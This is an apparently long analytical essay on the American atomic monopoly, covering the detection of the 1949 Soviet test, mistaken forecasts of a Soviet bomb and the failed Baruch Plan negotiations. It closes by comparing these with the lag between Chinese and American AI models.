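The Soviet government kept the test of 29 August secret. On 3 September, an American WB-29 weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska with filters for catching radioactive dust, and technicians in Alaska found traces of it on the filters. This discovery was the American detection system's 112th alert. Earthquakes and other natural events had caused the first 111.

On 9 September the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific, according to Foreign Policy. More aircraft collected samples, and the US Navy found debris in rainwater. The Americans also warned the British that the air mass would pass north of Scotland. Burr points out that the British might otherwise have missed important evidence, because their next routine sampling flight was not until 14 September. Chemical analysis showed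 that the bomb used plutonium and dated the explosion to the last days of August. Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it took place.

The announcement probably stunned Stalin, who did not know that the United States could detect a test from so far away. In its reply, the Soviet government did not admit to a test and tried to give the impression that it had possessed the bomb since 1947. If that had been true, the gap would have been about two years.

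The detection was partly luck, because the air force had only been running its network routinely since the spring of 1949 and might have missed a test a year earlier. According to one official account published by the National Security Archive, the network was ready two years before anyone expected it to find anything.

### Who guessed four years

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, thought another country could catch up in three or four years. On 30 September 1944, they sent a memorandum to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. President Roosevelt seemed to believe that Britain and the United States could keep the bomb to themselves after the war. According to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), the historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg see the memorandum as an attempt to correct this "cavalier" belief.

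Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, gave Truman a vaguer forecast on 25 April 1945. He said that no other nation could reach the American position for "some years", but that it was "practically certain" the United States could not keep that position indefinitely. He added that many scientists in many countries knew parts of the process, though only a few knew all of it.

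On 31 May 1945, the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on the bomb, discussed how long the Soviet Union would need to build its own. Some of those present thought three or four years. Groves said twenty, according to a history by the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI). He believed that the United States had secured most of the world's usable uranium. The committee then heard from the industrialists whose companies had built the plants, and concluded that the United States was three to ten years ahead in production facilities, according to OSTI.

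In June, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory gave their own estimate in the Franck Report, named after the physicist James Franck. They expected other countries to overcome the American head start in three or four years, and to draw level in eight or ten if the United States kept working hard. They argued that secrecy could not stop Soviet physicists from repeating the work, because those physicists had understood the basic science since 1940.

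In September 1945 Robert Patterson told Truman, in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*, that the scientists, industrialists and officers closest to the project had advised that the Soviet Union could produce atomic bombs in four to twenty years without outside help. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the basis for the American plan for international control, gave a similar range in March 1946.

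The table converts each forecast into dates. Those from 1944 and 1945 count from the Trinity test in July 1945.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Soviet bomb due | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | 3 to 4 years | 1948 to 1949 | Other countries had capable scientists |
| Stimson, April 1945 | "Some years" | No date | Few people knew the whole process |
| Some at the Interim Committee, May 1945 | 3 to 4 years | 1948 to 1949 | Secrets would not last |
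| Groves, May 1945 | 20 years | 1965 | American control of uranium |
| Industrialists, June 1945 | 3 to 10 years | 1948 to 1955 | Difficulty of building the plants |
| Franck Report, June 1945 | 3 to 4 years | 1948 to 1949 | Soviet physicists knew the basic science |
| Experts cited by Patterson, September 1945 | 4 to 20 years | 1949 to 1965 | Range of expert opinion |
| *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, March 1946 | 5 to 20 years | 1951 to 1966 | Range of expert opinion |

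The forecasts of three to four years missed by about six weeks, but they were somewhat lucky as well as good. The Americans had needed almost three years, so three to four was roughly the American time plus a margin. None of these forecasts allowed for spies inside the Manhattan Project, and the shortest probably allowed too little for how poor Soviet ore was. These two errors largely cancelled out. If espionage saved one or two years, an unaided Soviet Union would have taken five or six.

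Groves's forecast was far worse, although he knew more than anyone about building the plants. He expected the Soviets to take about seven times as long as he had taken. In the same debates, he argued that the bomb would give the United States a long-term military and diplomatic advantage, while Bush and Conant wanted an international body to control it. Each forecast suited the policy its maker supported, but it isn't clear whether the forecasts led to the policies or the other way round.

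### The forecast that stayed five years away

From 1946, analysts at the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which became part of the CIA, were responsible for forecasting the Soviet bomb. Many of ORE's nuclear specialists had worked on the Manhattan Project. The next table lists ORE's main forecasts, along with the British forecast of July 1948 and the American joint estimate of July 1949. The dates up to 1948 come mostly from Steury, and the later ones from Burr.

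| Date of estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date | Years until the most probable date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 | About 5 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | Not given | |
| December 1947 | 1951 | Not given, but "doubtful" before 1953 | More than 5 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | 5 |
| July 1948 (British) | Not given | By January 1951 | At most 2.5 |
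| July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | 4 |

The most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was about five years away in October 1946 and still about five years away 20 months later, in July 1948. Over that period, the forecast narrowed from anywhere between 1950 and 1953 to mid-1953, the wrong end of the range. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949) kept that date on 1 July 1949. It also moved further from the truth by ruling out a test before mid-1951 if the Soviets were using only one method to produce bomb material.

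Steury writes that the estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb last appeared in a CIA report on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. But Burr found the same estimate in a paper of 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it.

One of these estimates came very close. In June 1947 the analysts believed the Soviets had at most a small reactor like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. As a worst case, they assumed Soviet work would continue at the American pace. The Americans had taken 31.5 months to get from that reactor to Trinity, and 31.5 months from 1 June 1947 gives mid-January 1950.

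The Soviets took 32 months from F-1 to their test, almost exactly as long as the Americans. American experience was therefore an excellent guide to this stretch of the work, although Steury argues that it was not a valid timetable for the Soviet programme. The analysts' worst-case date was off by less than five months, mainly because F-1 had started five months before the date they used. Their serious mistake was to treat the American pace as an extreme possibility and add several years to get a probable date.

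### Uranium and calcium

Analysts added those extra years mainly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. Prewar geological surveys had shown no rich deposits there, and the analysts, who were trained as scientists, trusted such data. They did not know that by 1946 the Soviets were mining uranium ore in the Urals that was poorer than North American ore but usable.

The evidence that should have corrected this came from Bitterfeld, a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer reported that the plant was making 500 kilograms of highly purified calcium a day for the Soviet Union. By mid-January it was shipping 30 tons a month. American plants made only three to five tons of calcium a year, so Bitterfeld was producing about 70 to 120 times as much. The only plausible use for such pure calcium on that scale was to extract uranium metal from ore.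 In July 1947 a source supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of the calcium bound for Riehl's plant at Elektrostal.

The CIA calculated from the calcium that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The June 1947 report, which Steury quotes, discusses the calcium, although Burr says that ORE failed to consider this information. The analysts inferred from the calcium that the Soviets were building two large plutonium reactors, but rejected the inference because the estimated uranium reserves of 2,200 tons could not support such a project. At 60 tons a month, those reserves would last about three years.

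So they trusted the estimate based on pre-war geology over a conflicting one based on current shipments. A year later they began to doubt it. In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), Hillenkoetter told Truman that Soviet reserves were larger than previously thought, but left the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb at mid-1953. ORE raised only its estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could eventually make.

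The same memorandum reported that "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. That may well have been true, but the information was a year old, and the production reactor near Chelyabinsk had started up only weeks before Hillenkoetter signed the memorandum.

In 1949 the analysts had evidence of what looked like a plutonium extraction plant. A version of their estimate published by the National Security Archive shows that this evidence was a reason for keeping mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb. The analysts thought they might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets had built the plant before they had any plutonium to extract, as the Americans had done during the war. They also estimated that the Soviet Union had accumulated 1,325 to 2,150 tons of uranium oxide, and thought the lower figure more likely.

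By March 1948, CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union. The analysts' best witnesses were Germans. In 1946 the physicist Adolf Krebs visited Elektrostal for a job interview with Riehl, was allowed home and promptly crossed to the Western side of Berlin, where he described Riehl's electric furnaces. From letters and interviews like these, analysts could learn where the German scientists were working and roughly on what scale, but not how close the Soviets were to a bomb.

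American analysts' ignorance of the spies in the Manhattan Project was a worse gap. Throughout these years ORE believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from espionage, and Steury found the same view in a CIA estimate of July 1950, five months after the British arrested Fuchs. But even if the analysts had known about Fuchs and subtracted one or two years from their forecast, they would have predicted a Soviet bomb between mid-1951 and mid-1952. Espionage therefore explains at most about half of the 46-month error in their most probable date.

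The British forecast was also based on uranium supplies and left out the benefits of espionage, but it was wrong by at most 16 months. So the shared assumption about uranium can't explain the whole American error either. Steury suggests that ORE paid too little attention to the subject. It wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb, and was busy with Berlin, Italy and the risk of war in Europe. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris.

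After the test, Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had been wrong by "a few months". He was comparing the test with mid-1950, the earliest date in the estimates, as the CIA's October 1949 memorandum also does. The chairman then read out the most probable date, mid-1953, and Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". The History News Network uses both dates when it says the test came one to four years sooner than analysts had expected.

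Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, was harsher than his director. Six days after Truman's announcement, he complained of "the almost total failure of conventional intelligence" on the Soviet bomb, by which he meant the reliance on old geological data.

### A test is not an arsenal

The Soviet Union had no second bomb ready the day after the test. According to the encyclopedia article *Joe 1* (the American name for the test), it completed a pilot series of five bombs by March 1950 and began serial production in December 1951. The second test came in the autumn of 1951, two years after the first. The CIA's *Soviet Atomic Energy Estimate* (1951) reported that the second test gave no reason to revise the July 1951 forecast.

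The table shows how many bombs each country had at the end of each year. The American figures are the US government's declassified totals, and the Soviet ones are estimates by outside researchers. The last column shows the Soviet lag, measured as the number of years since the American stockpile was the size of the Soviet one, assuming steady growth within each year.

| End of year | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag in years |
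|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 | |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 | 3.7 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 4.0 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | 4.4 |

By this measure the Soviet Union stayed about four years behind long after its first test ended the American monopoly. The American lead grew from 169 bombs in 1949 to more than 1,000 in 1953.

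The estimates of the Soviet stockpile for 1950 to 1952 may be too high. According to Burr, the Soviets had at most a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and didn't start large-scale production until 1953. If a handful means five, the lag then was 5.6 years rather than 3.7. The Soviet Union took over six years after Trinity to get those few usable weapons and about eight to start producing them in quantity.

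The American arsenal was small for most of the monopoly too. In November 1945 Groves told the senators that the project was losing key people because Congress had not decided its future. About 45,000 people were running the plants and laboratories, and he expected fewer than 35,000 within two years. "The pressure of time is gone," he said. At the end of 1947, halfway through the monopoly, the United States had 13 bombs. It built most of its August 1949 arsenal in the preceding year and a half.

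After the test, American forecasters erred in the other direction, overestimating Soviet capability. In October 1949 the air force estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States and return, and could reach targets further east on one-way flights. Burr notes that this estimate had little to do with the actual Soviet arsenal. In April 1950 the government report NSC 68 called for a massive increase in American military spending, partly because of the Soviet bomb. Stalin agreed to support North Korea's invasion of the South, and Burr argues that the bomb had emboldened him. The Soviet Union had about five bombs at the time.

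## What did the United States try to build while it alone had the bomb?

The United States proposed an international authority that would own or run every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb. It spent the first 17.5 months of its atomic monopoly designing this authority and negotiating over it at the United Nations. The talks continued for much of the remaining 32 months but got no closer to agreement.

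| Step | Date | Months since the previous step | Months of monopoly left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson's memorandum | 11 September 1945 | 1.9 (since Trinity) | 47.6 |
| Truman–Attlee–King declaration | 15 November 1945 | 2.1 | 45.4 |
| Founding of the UN Atomic Energy Commission | 24 January 1946 | 2.3 | 43.1 |
| Acheson–Lilienthal report | 17 March 1946 | 1.7 | 41.4 |
| Baruch's speech | 14 June 1946 | 2.9 | 38.5 |
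| Gromyko's counter-proposal | 19 June 1946 | 0.2 | 38.3 |
| Vote in the Commission | 30 December 1946 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| First Soviet test | 29 August 1949 | 32.0 | 0 |

### From a direct offer to a UN commission

Henry Stimson, about to retire as Secretary of War, wanted to make the Soviet Union an offer directly. *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945) suggested that the United States stop making and improving atomic bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. The United States would lock away the bombs it had, and none of the three would use one unless all three agreed. Other countries could join later. Stimson doubted that the Soviets would take a proposal from a large conference seriously.

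A few months earlier, he had wanted the Soviet Union to give its citizens more freedom before the United States shared anything. By September he thought this demand would only cause resentment.

The cabinet discussed Stimson's idea on 21 September. Some of those present thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the early plans for controlling atomic energy. Stimson's successor, Patterson, supported him in writing.

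Truman chose instead to negotiate at the United Nations. Vannevar Bush, one of the two science administrators who had forecast a Soviet bomb in three or four years, had proposed the idea. According to OSTI, Truman and his Secretary of State, James Byrnes, both liked it, and Byrnes particularly liked that it postponed direct, substantive talks with the Soviets. Under Bush's plan, countries would first exchange scientific information and then admit inspectors. In the last stage, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

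Byrnes asked what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. Groves and Bush suggested a voluntary step to ensure that the material could be used in bombs only after a period of preparation, so that nobody need fear a sudden attack. The American and Soviet atomic programmes both continued unhindered throughout the negotiations.

On 15 November 1945, Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, declared international control essential and called for a UN commission. They also admitted that no system of safeguards could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons. The Soviet Union agreed to the commission at a foreign ministers' meeting in Moscow in December, and the UN General Assembly founded it on 24 January 1946. The assembly asked the commission's 12 members for proposals on sharing basic science, keeping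 atomic energy peaceful, removing atomic weapons from national arsenals and protecting countries that complied from those that cheated.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The United States still had no detailed plan. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public electricity company. Its expert advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, did most of the work. Ten weeks after its appointment, the committee sent Byrnes *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946).

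The advisers concluded that inspection alone would not be enough. If countries could run their own plants that produced uranium and plutonium, an inspector would have to work out whether a legal plant was serving an illegal purpose. They proposed giving all such work to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own and operate the mines, refineries and plants that produced bomb material, and do its own research on atomic explosives. Inspectors who found anyone else running a dangerous plant would then know at once that it was illegal.

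Countries could still do research and generate power, using "denatured" fuel that the authority supplied. Denaturing meant mixing in another isotope (a variant of the same element) that would make the fuel useless for bombs unless somebody built a complicated plant to remove it. Other scientists soon criticised the report for relying on this idea, and denaturing never worked as its supporters had hoped.

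The advisers also planned for the authority's possible collapse. Each country could then seize the plants on its territory, so the authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country would end up far ahead. The Los Alamos National Laboratory describes this approach to enforcement as relying on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

### Baruch's changes

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, mainly because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and changed it in several ways. He left most mining and refining to private industry under the authority's supervision, and he made a survey of the world's uranium one of the first steps.

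Baruch's most controversial change concerned punishment. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the Commission on 14 June, called for swift and certain penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto any penalty. Baruch wanted to remove this veto in atomic matters, since otherwise a great power could break the agreement and then veto its own punishment.

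He argued that there would be no time for a long debate. Another country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, he said. But once the authority had built plants around the world and the basic knowledge was public, a country that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The plan would therefore have shortened the warning time but made violations easier to recognise.

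Countries would first have to agree on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set up the punishments. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over all its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. Baruch said the authority's charter should fix the stages, but he offered no dates.

TIME reported that delegates received the speech warmly but criticised the veto clause in private. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch was fighting over something that didn't matter. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it, and a vote in the Security Council would hardly affect that decision. The Commission partly conceded the point in its final report. According to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the report noted that a grave violation might give other countries the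 right of self-defence, which the Charter already recognised. But Baruch had made so much of the veto in public that he had little room to compromise.

### The Soviet plan

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal that reversed the order of the American plan. As the Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946) reported in a cable that evening, he proposed a convention whose members would promise not to make, keep or use atomic weapons, and would destroy their stocks within three months of signing. (Zaidi and Dafoe count the three months from the convention's entry into force.) One committee would meanwhile consider how to police the ban and what sanctions to impose, and another would organise the exchange of scientific and industrial information.

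Gromyko also argued that the American lead could not last. According to a newspaper report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, he told the Commission that the secret would inevitably become the property of many countries.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Set up the authority, survey uranium | Ban the bomb, destroy stocks |
| American bombs | Given up last, no date | Destroyed within three months |
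| Plants that could make bomb material | Under the international authority | No international ownership |
| Checking | Free access for the authority's staff | Left to a committee |
| Punishment | International, without a veto | Under each country's own laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

Each country's plan required the other to take the main risk first. The Americans had sent most of their wartime army home and saw the bomb as their way to counter Soviet troops in Europe. Gromyko's plan would have required them to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building one. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to reveal their uranium and plants while the Americans were still making bombs. The United States had fewer than ten bombs at the time, so its plants and knowledge were probably worth more than the stock Gromyko wanted destroyed.

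### Ten votes to none

The Soviet position shifted slightly in the autumn of 1946. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, traces this through Stalin's cables. On 12 October the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, complained that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 9 November he approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for special inspection bodies.

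This didn't bring the two plans much closer. The inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Molotov had also just denounced Baruch's plan before the General Assembly as a way to keep the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with their own. Holloway reads the cables as evidence that Stalin and Molotov took the negotiations seriously as politics, but not as evidence that they expected or wanted an agreement.

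The Commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. OSTI dates the vote to 31 December, which *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946) gives as the day the report was due at the Security Council. Truman called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal" in a message to Baruch. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so a majority in the Commission was not enough. Baruch left his post on 4 January.

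OSTI calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, but the Security Council asked the Commission for a second report that March. By the middle of the year Oppenheimer, the plan's main designer, was urging Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks. The Commission's third report was on the Security Council's agenda in June 1948 (*Security Council Official Records*, 1948). In November 1948, Soviet negotiators had instructions to treat a proposed system of production quotas as useless without a ban on atomic weapons. Gromyko had also demanded in June 1946 that a ban come first.

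### The case that time was not the problem

Both plans had been proposed with 38 months of the monopoly left, but neither side gave way on the main points in that time. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the American government had given up hope of an agreement by mid-1946 and, like the Soviets, kept negotiating mainly for propaganda. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

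Stalin was one of the causes. In August 1945, before the United States had offered him anything, he ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. Holloway adds that Stalin wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his. Gromyko was speaking with hindsight, but nothing in the cables Holloway describes contradicts him.

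Stalin also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country, and patience could not have resolved this conflict of interests. American officers wanted to know where the Soviet plants were and how far the work had got. They could also have used that information to choose bombing targets, so an inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have endangered the Soviet Union.

The monopoly made agreement harder. Stimson had warned that if the Americans negotiated with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more distrustful and work even harder to get their own. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, compared the talks to a card game in a letter to Truman in July 1946. He argued that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to show both before the Americans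 decided whether to continue playing. *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, asked why the United States should be free to make bombs through most of the process.

If Stimson and Wallace were right, a longer monopoly would have prolonged distrust. Zaidi and Dafoe list five changes that might have led to international control, including a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position and leaders who worried much more about an arms race. A longer monopoly is not among the five, and it would have postponed one of them, equality between the two countries in both atomic and conventional forces.

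American leaders were also divided about what they wanted. Byrnes left key passages about the stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow in December 1945, and Truman made him put them back. Byrnes had kept sceptical members of Congress out of his planning, and they retaliated by undermining his plans. The armed forces opposed international control. The atomic scientists, its keenest supporters, spent much of 1946 fighting over whether civilians or soldiers should run the American programme.

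Historians disagree about whether the final American offer was sincere. Shane Maddock suggests that Baruch designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy", while Gregg Herken, the historian on whom Zaidi and Dafoe rely most, puts more weight on Baruch's vanity. *The Baruch Plan*, a study the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in the 1970s as the United States prepared for arms talks with the Soviets, calls the plan an early and serious attempt. If the offer was insincere, its failure would be poor evidence that a sincere one would have failed.

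Historians also disagree about the effects of Soviet spying. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada and the United States broke in February 1946, and public support for international control fell sharply. Katherine Sibley argues that espionage damaged American trust in the Soviet Union, whereas Herken thinks it had little effect on policy.

Zaidi and Dafoe's conclusion has some limits. They wrote their study at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, to draw lessons for later technologies, and they acknowledge that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one. But Stalin's cables mostly support their conclusion.

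### The case that it mattered

American leaders might have tried harder if they had known how little time they had. Groves expected the monopoly to last twenty years. In early 1946 Truman also believed it would last a long time, a belief that Zaidi and Dafoe trace directly to Groves. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to a compromise because they thought the United States would dominate atomic weapons for decades anyway. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

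Secrecy protected Groves's forecast from criticism. Bush, his colleague James Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard all thought the Soviets could find enough uranium to build a bomb fairly quickly, but the Manhattan Project's rules kept them from arguing their case widely. Groves also treated the American uranium purchases as a state secret, so he could answer his critics by pointing out that they hadn't seen all the evidence.

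But a better forecast would not necessarily have produced a better offer. Bush had made one of the shortest forecasts, and his plan still let the United States keep its bombs until the end. In polls from September 1945, about 90% of Americans also thought other countries would soon have the bomb, but about 70% did not want to share the secret.

If American officials had expected a Soviet bomb sooner, they might also have found force more attractive, since Zaidi and Dafoe think overconfidence helped to restrain American hawks. Some Americans, including the military analyst George Eliot, proposed using the monopoly as a threat. Eliot wanted to make the Soviets choose between accepting the Baruch Plan and having their atomic plants bombed. The government never did this, because the public was tired of war, the United States had few bombs and little idea where the targets were, and the Soviet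 army could have overrun much of Europe in response.

Time may have mattered more at the beginning. Nine months passed between Stimson's memorandum and Baruch's speech, and relations worsened quickly in the last four. Besides the spy scandal, February and March 1946 brought Churchill's "Iron Curtain" speech and a crisis over Iran. The American diplomat George Kennan also sent Washington his "Long Telegram", arguing that the Soviet Union was expansionist by nature and that cooperation would not work. A direct offer in autumn 1945 would have come before all of this.

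Stimson accepted that his offer would be a gamble that might let the Soviets build a bomb slightly sooner. He thought whether they needed four years or twenty mattered much less than whether they would be cooperative partners when they succeeded. The historian John Lewis Gaddis objects to early concessions because he thinks Truman weakened his bargaining position in late 1945 by committing the United States to international control without getting anything in return.

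Stimson was probably too late anyway, because Stalin had ordered the bomb built 22 days before Stimson wrote his memorandum. The historian Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating, which suggests that who led the Soviet Union mattered more than a few months' delay in Washington.

In 1944, more than a year before Stimson proposed approaching the Soviets, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell them about the project and begin talks on international control before anyone had a bomb. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime, and Roosevelt seems to have concluded mainly that Bohr might be a security risk. Zaidi and Dafoe think Roosevelt would probably have handled atomic policy differently from Truman if he had lived. But the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko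 think Truman was at first more willing to cooperate with the Soviet Union than Roosevelt had been at the end of his life.

Bohr's approach would at least have reached Stalin before he made the bomb a national priority. It might have had less effect than Bohr hoped, because Soviet agents were already sending Stalin's scientists reports from inside the Manhattan Project.

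## Do the four years and the months measure the same thing?

The four years and the seven months don't measure quite the same thing, and comparing them directly makes the two gaps look more different than they are. The Soviet Union took four years to match one American capability, while the seven months are the average of a rolling lag that began in 2023 and hasn't ended. The closer equivalent of the four years is the time Chinese companies have taken to match particular American models, which is four to 14 months for the milestones compared below. AI also advances more in a month now than it did in 2023.

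People compared AI with the bomb long before Chinese models were close to American ones. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) used the dates when the first five nuclear powers tested their bombs to judge how long one government might be the only one with advanced AI. Nick Bostrom included a table of similar races in *Superintelligence* (2014). Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* essays, that the leader in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will have a decisive military advantage. Aalborg University, which teaches the essay, summarises this as an advantage comparable to nuclear weapons and calls his view one of the most hawkish in the mainstream. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* suggested that the AI race had perhaps the highest stakes since the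 bomb. Aschenbrenner and Axios compare the stakes, while Shulman, Armstrong and Bostrom also compare the lengths of the gaps.

### One date and a moving average

The rolling lag describes a lead that the United States still holds. In early 2026 Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and no Chinese model has taken the top score since then. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the American lead had lasted 44 months by late November 2026, five months less than the atomic monopoly. But on Epoch AI's index, no level of capability stayed exclusively American for more than 14 months.

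Individual companies keep their leads for much less time. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article in The Decoder, reports an analysis by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI in which GPT-4 held the top score for about a year and o1 for just over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. One government held the atomic monopoly, whereas several American companies share the lead in AI and keep overtaking each other.

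The Soviet atomic programme also stayed behind the American one, by roughly four years for a decade. The first American reactor started in December 1942 and the first Soviet one in December 1946, almost 49 months later. The first large American reactor for making plutonium started in September 1944, and its Soviet counterpart about 45 months later. The first tests were 49.5 months apart. The Soviet test in August 1949 ended the American monopoly, but the Soviet stockpile then stayed about four years behind the American one.

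The Soviet test mattered so much because a single explosion shows that a country has an atomic bomb. AI capabilities arrive more gradually. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American model succeeded six or seven times out of ten. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Whether China has "caught up" on this task depends on whether one success is enough.

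### Milestone against milestone

Bostrom's table covers six technologies that the superpowers considered strategically important. He gives the gaps between the first country and the second as 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. The last column of the table below shows how some of these gaps change if a different event counts as the milestone.

| Milestone | First | Second | Gap in months | With another definition |
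|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 49 | |
| Hydrogen bomb | US, November 1952 | USSR, November 1955 | 36 | 9, to the Soviet test of August 1953 |
| Satellite | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 | |
| Human in space | USSR, April 1961 | US, May 1961 | 1 | 10, to the first American in orbit |
| Intercontinental missile in service | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 4 | 15, with the USSR first, for full-range test flights |
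| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 | |

The dates are mostly accurate, with one inconsistency. Bostrom's table gives 1953 for the Soviet hydrogen bomb, but his gap of 36 months fits only the test of November 1955. According to a note in the book, the 1953 bomb involved some fusion, while the 1955 one was the first to get most of its power from fusion. Bostrom says such gaps are often somewhat arbitrary because they depend on what counts as an equivalent capability. Analysts have the same problem when they decide which American model a Chinese one has matched.

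The next table treats AI models the same way. The gaps come from Epoch AI's scores, except the one between the first reasoning models, which is the time between their releases.

| Milestone | First American model | First Chinese model | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's score | GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 14 |
| A strong reasoning model | o1-preview, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 4 |
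| o1's score | o1, December 2024 | R1's update, May 2025 | 5 |
| o3's score (re-estimated) | o3, April 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro's score (re-estimated) | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7 |

The AI gaps look less unusual next to these six races than next to the atomic bomb alone. Half of the gaps Bostrom lists are four months or shorter, and the atomic bomb's is the second longest. The gaps were short where both countries were already well advanced. For example, the American and Soviet governments had each announced plans for a satellite in 1955, so the Americans were not starting from nothing when Sputnik was launched in 1957. In July 1945, by contrast, the Soviet Union still had to build an industry that the United States already had. Chinese companies were already training large language models when GPT-4 came out, so their position was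 more like that of the Americans in 1957 than that of the Soviet Union in 1945.

China was much further behind in the nuclear and space races. By the dates in Bostrom's table, it tested an atomic bomb 19 years after the United States, launched a satellite 13 years after the Soviet Union and put a person into space 42 years after the Soviets did. A gap of only months between the United States and China is therefore new, however it should be compared with the Soviet catch-up in 1949.

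Frontier models now depend on tens of thousands of scarce chips, which makes them more like nuclear weapons in their need for new physical infrastructure. In 2014, Bostrom reasonably thought that mathematical inventions might be a closer parallel to AI than nuclear weapons, because they need no such infrastructure. He considered large software projects closer still, but noted that their lags are hard to date because companies release software in stages and competing programs don't do exactly the same things.

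### How far is seven months?

The gap in capability that a lag represents depends on how fast the leader is improving. One measure of capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a model that is 14 months behind is two doublings behind and manages tasks a quarter as long as the leader's. If it doubles every four months, a model that is seven months behind is 1.75 doublings behind and manages tasks 30% as long, so half the lag leaves almost the same gap in capability.

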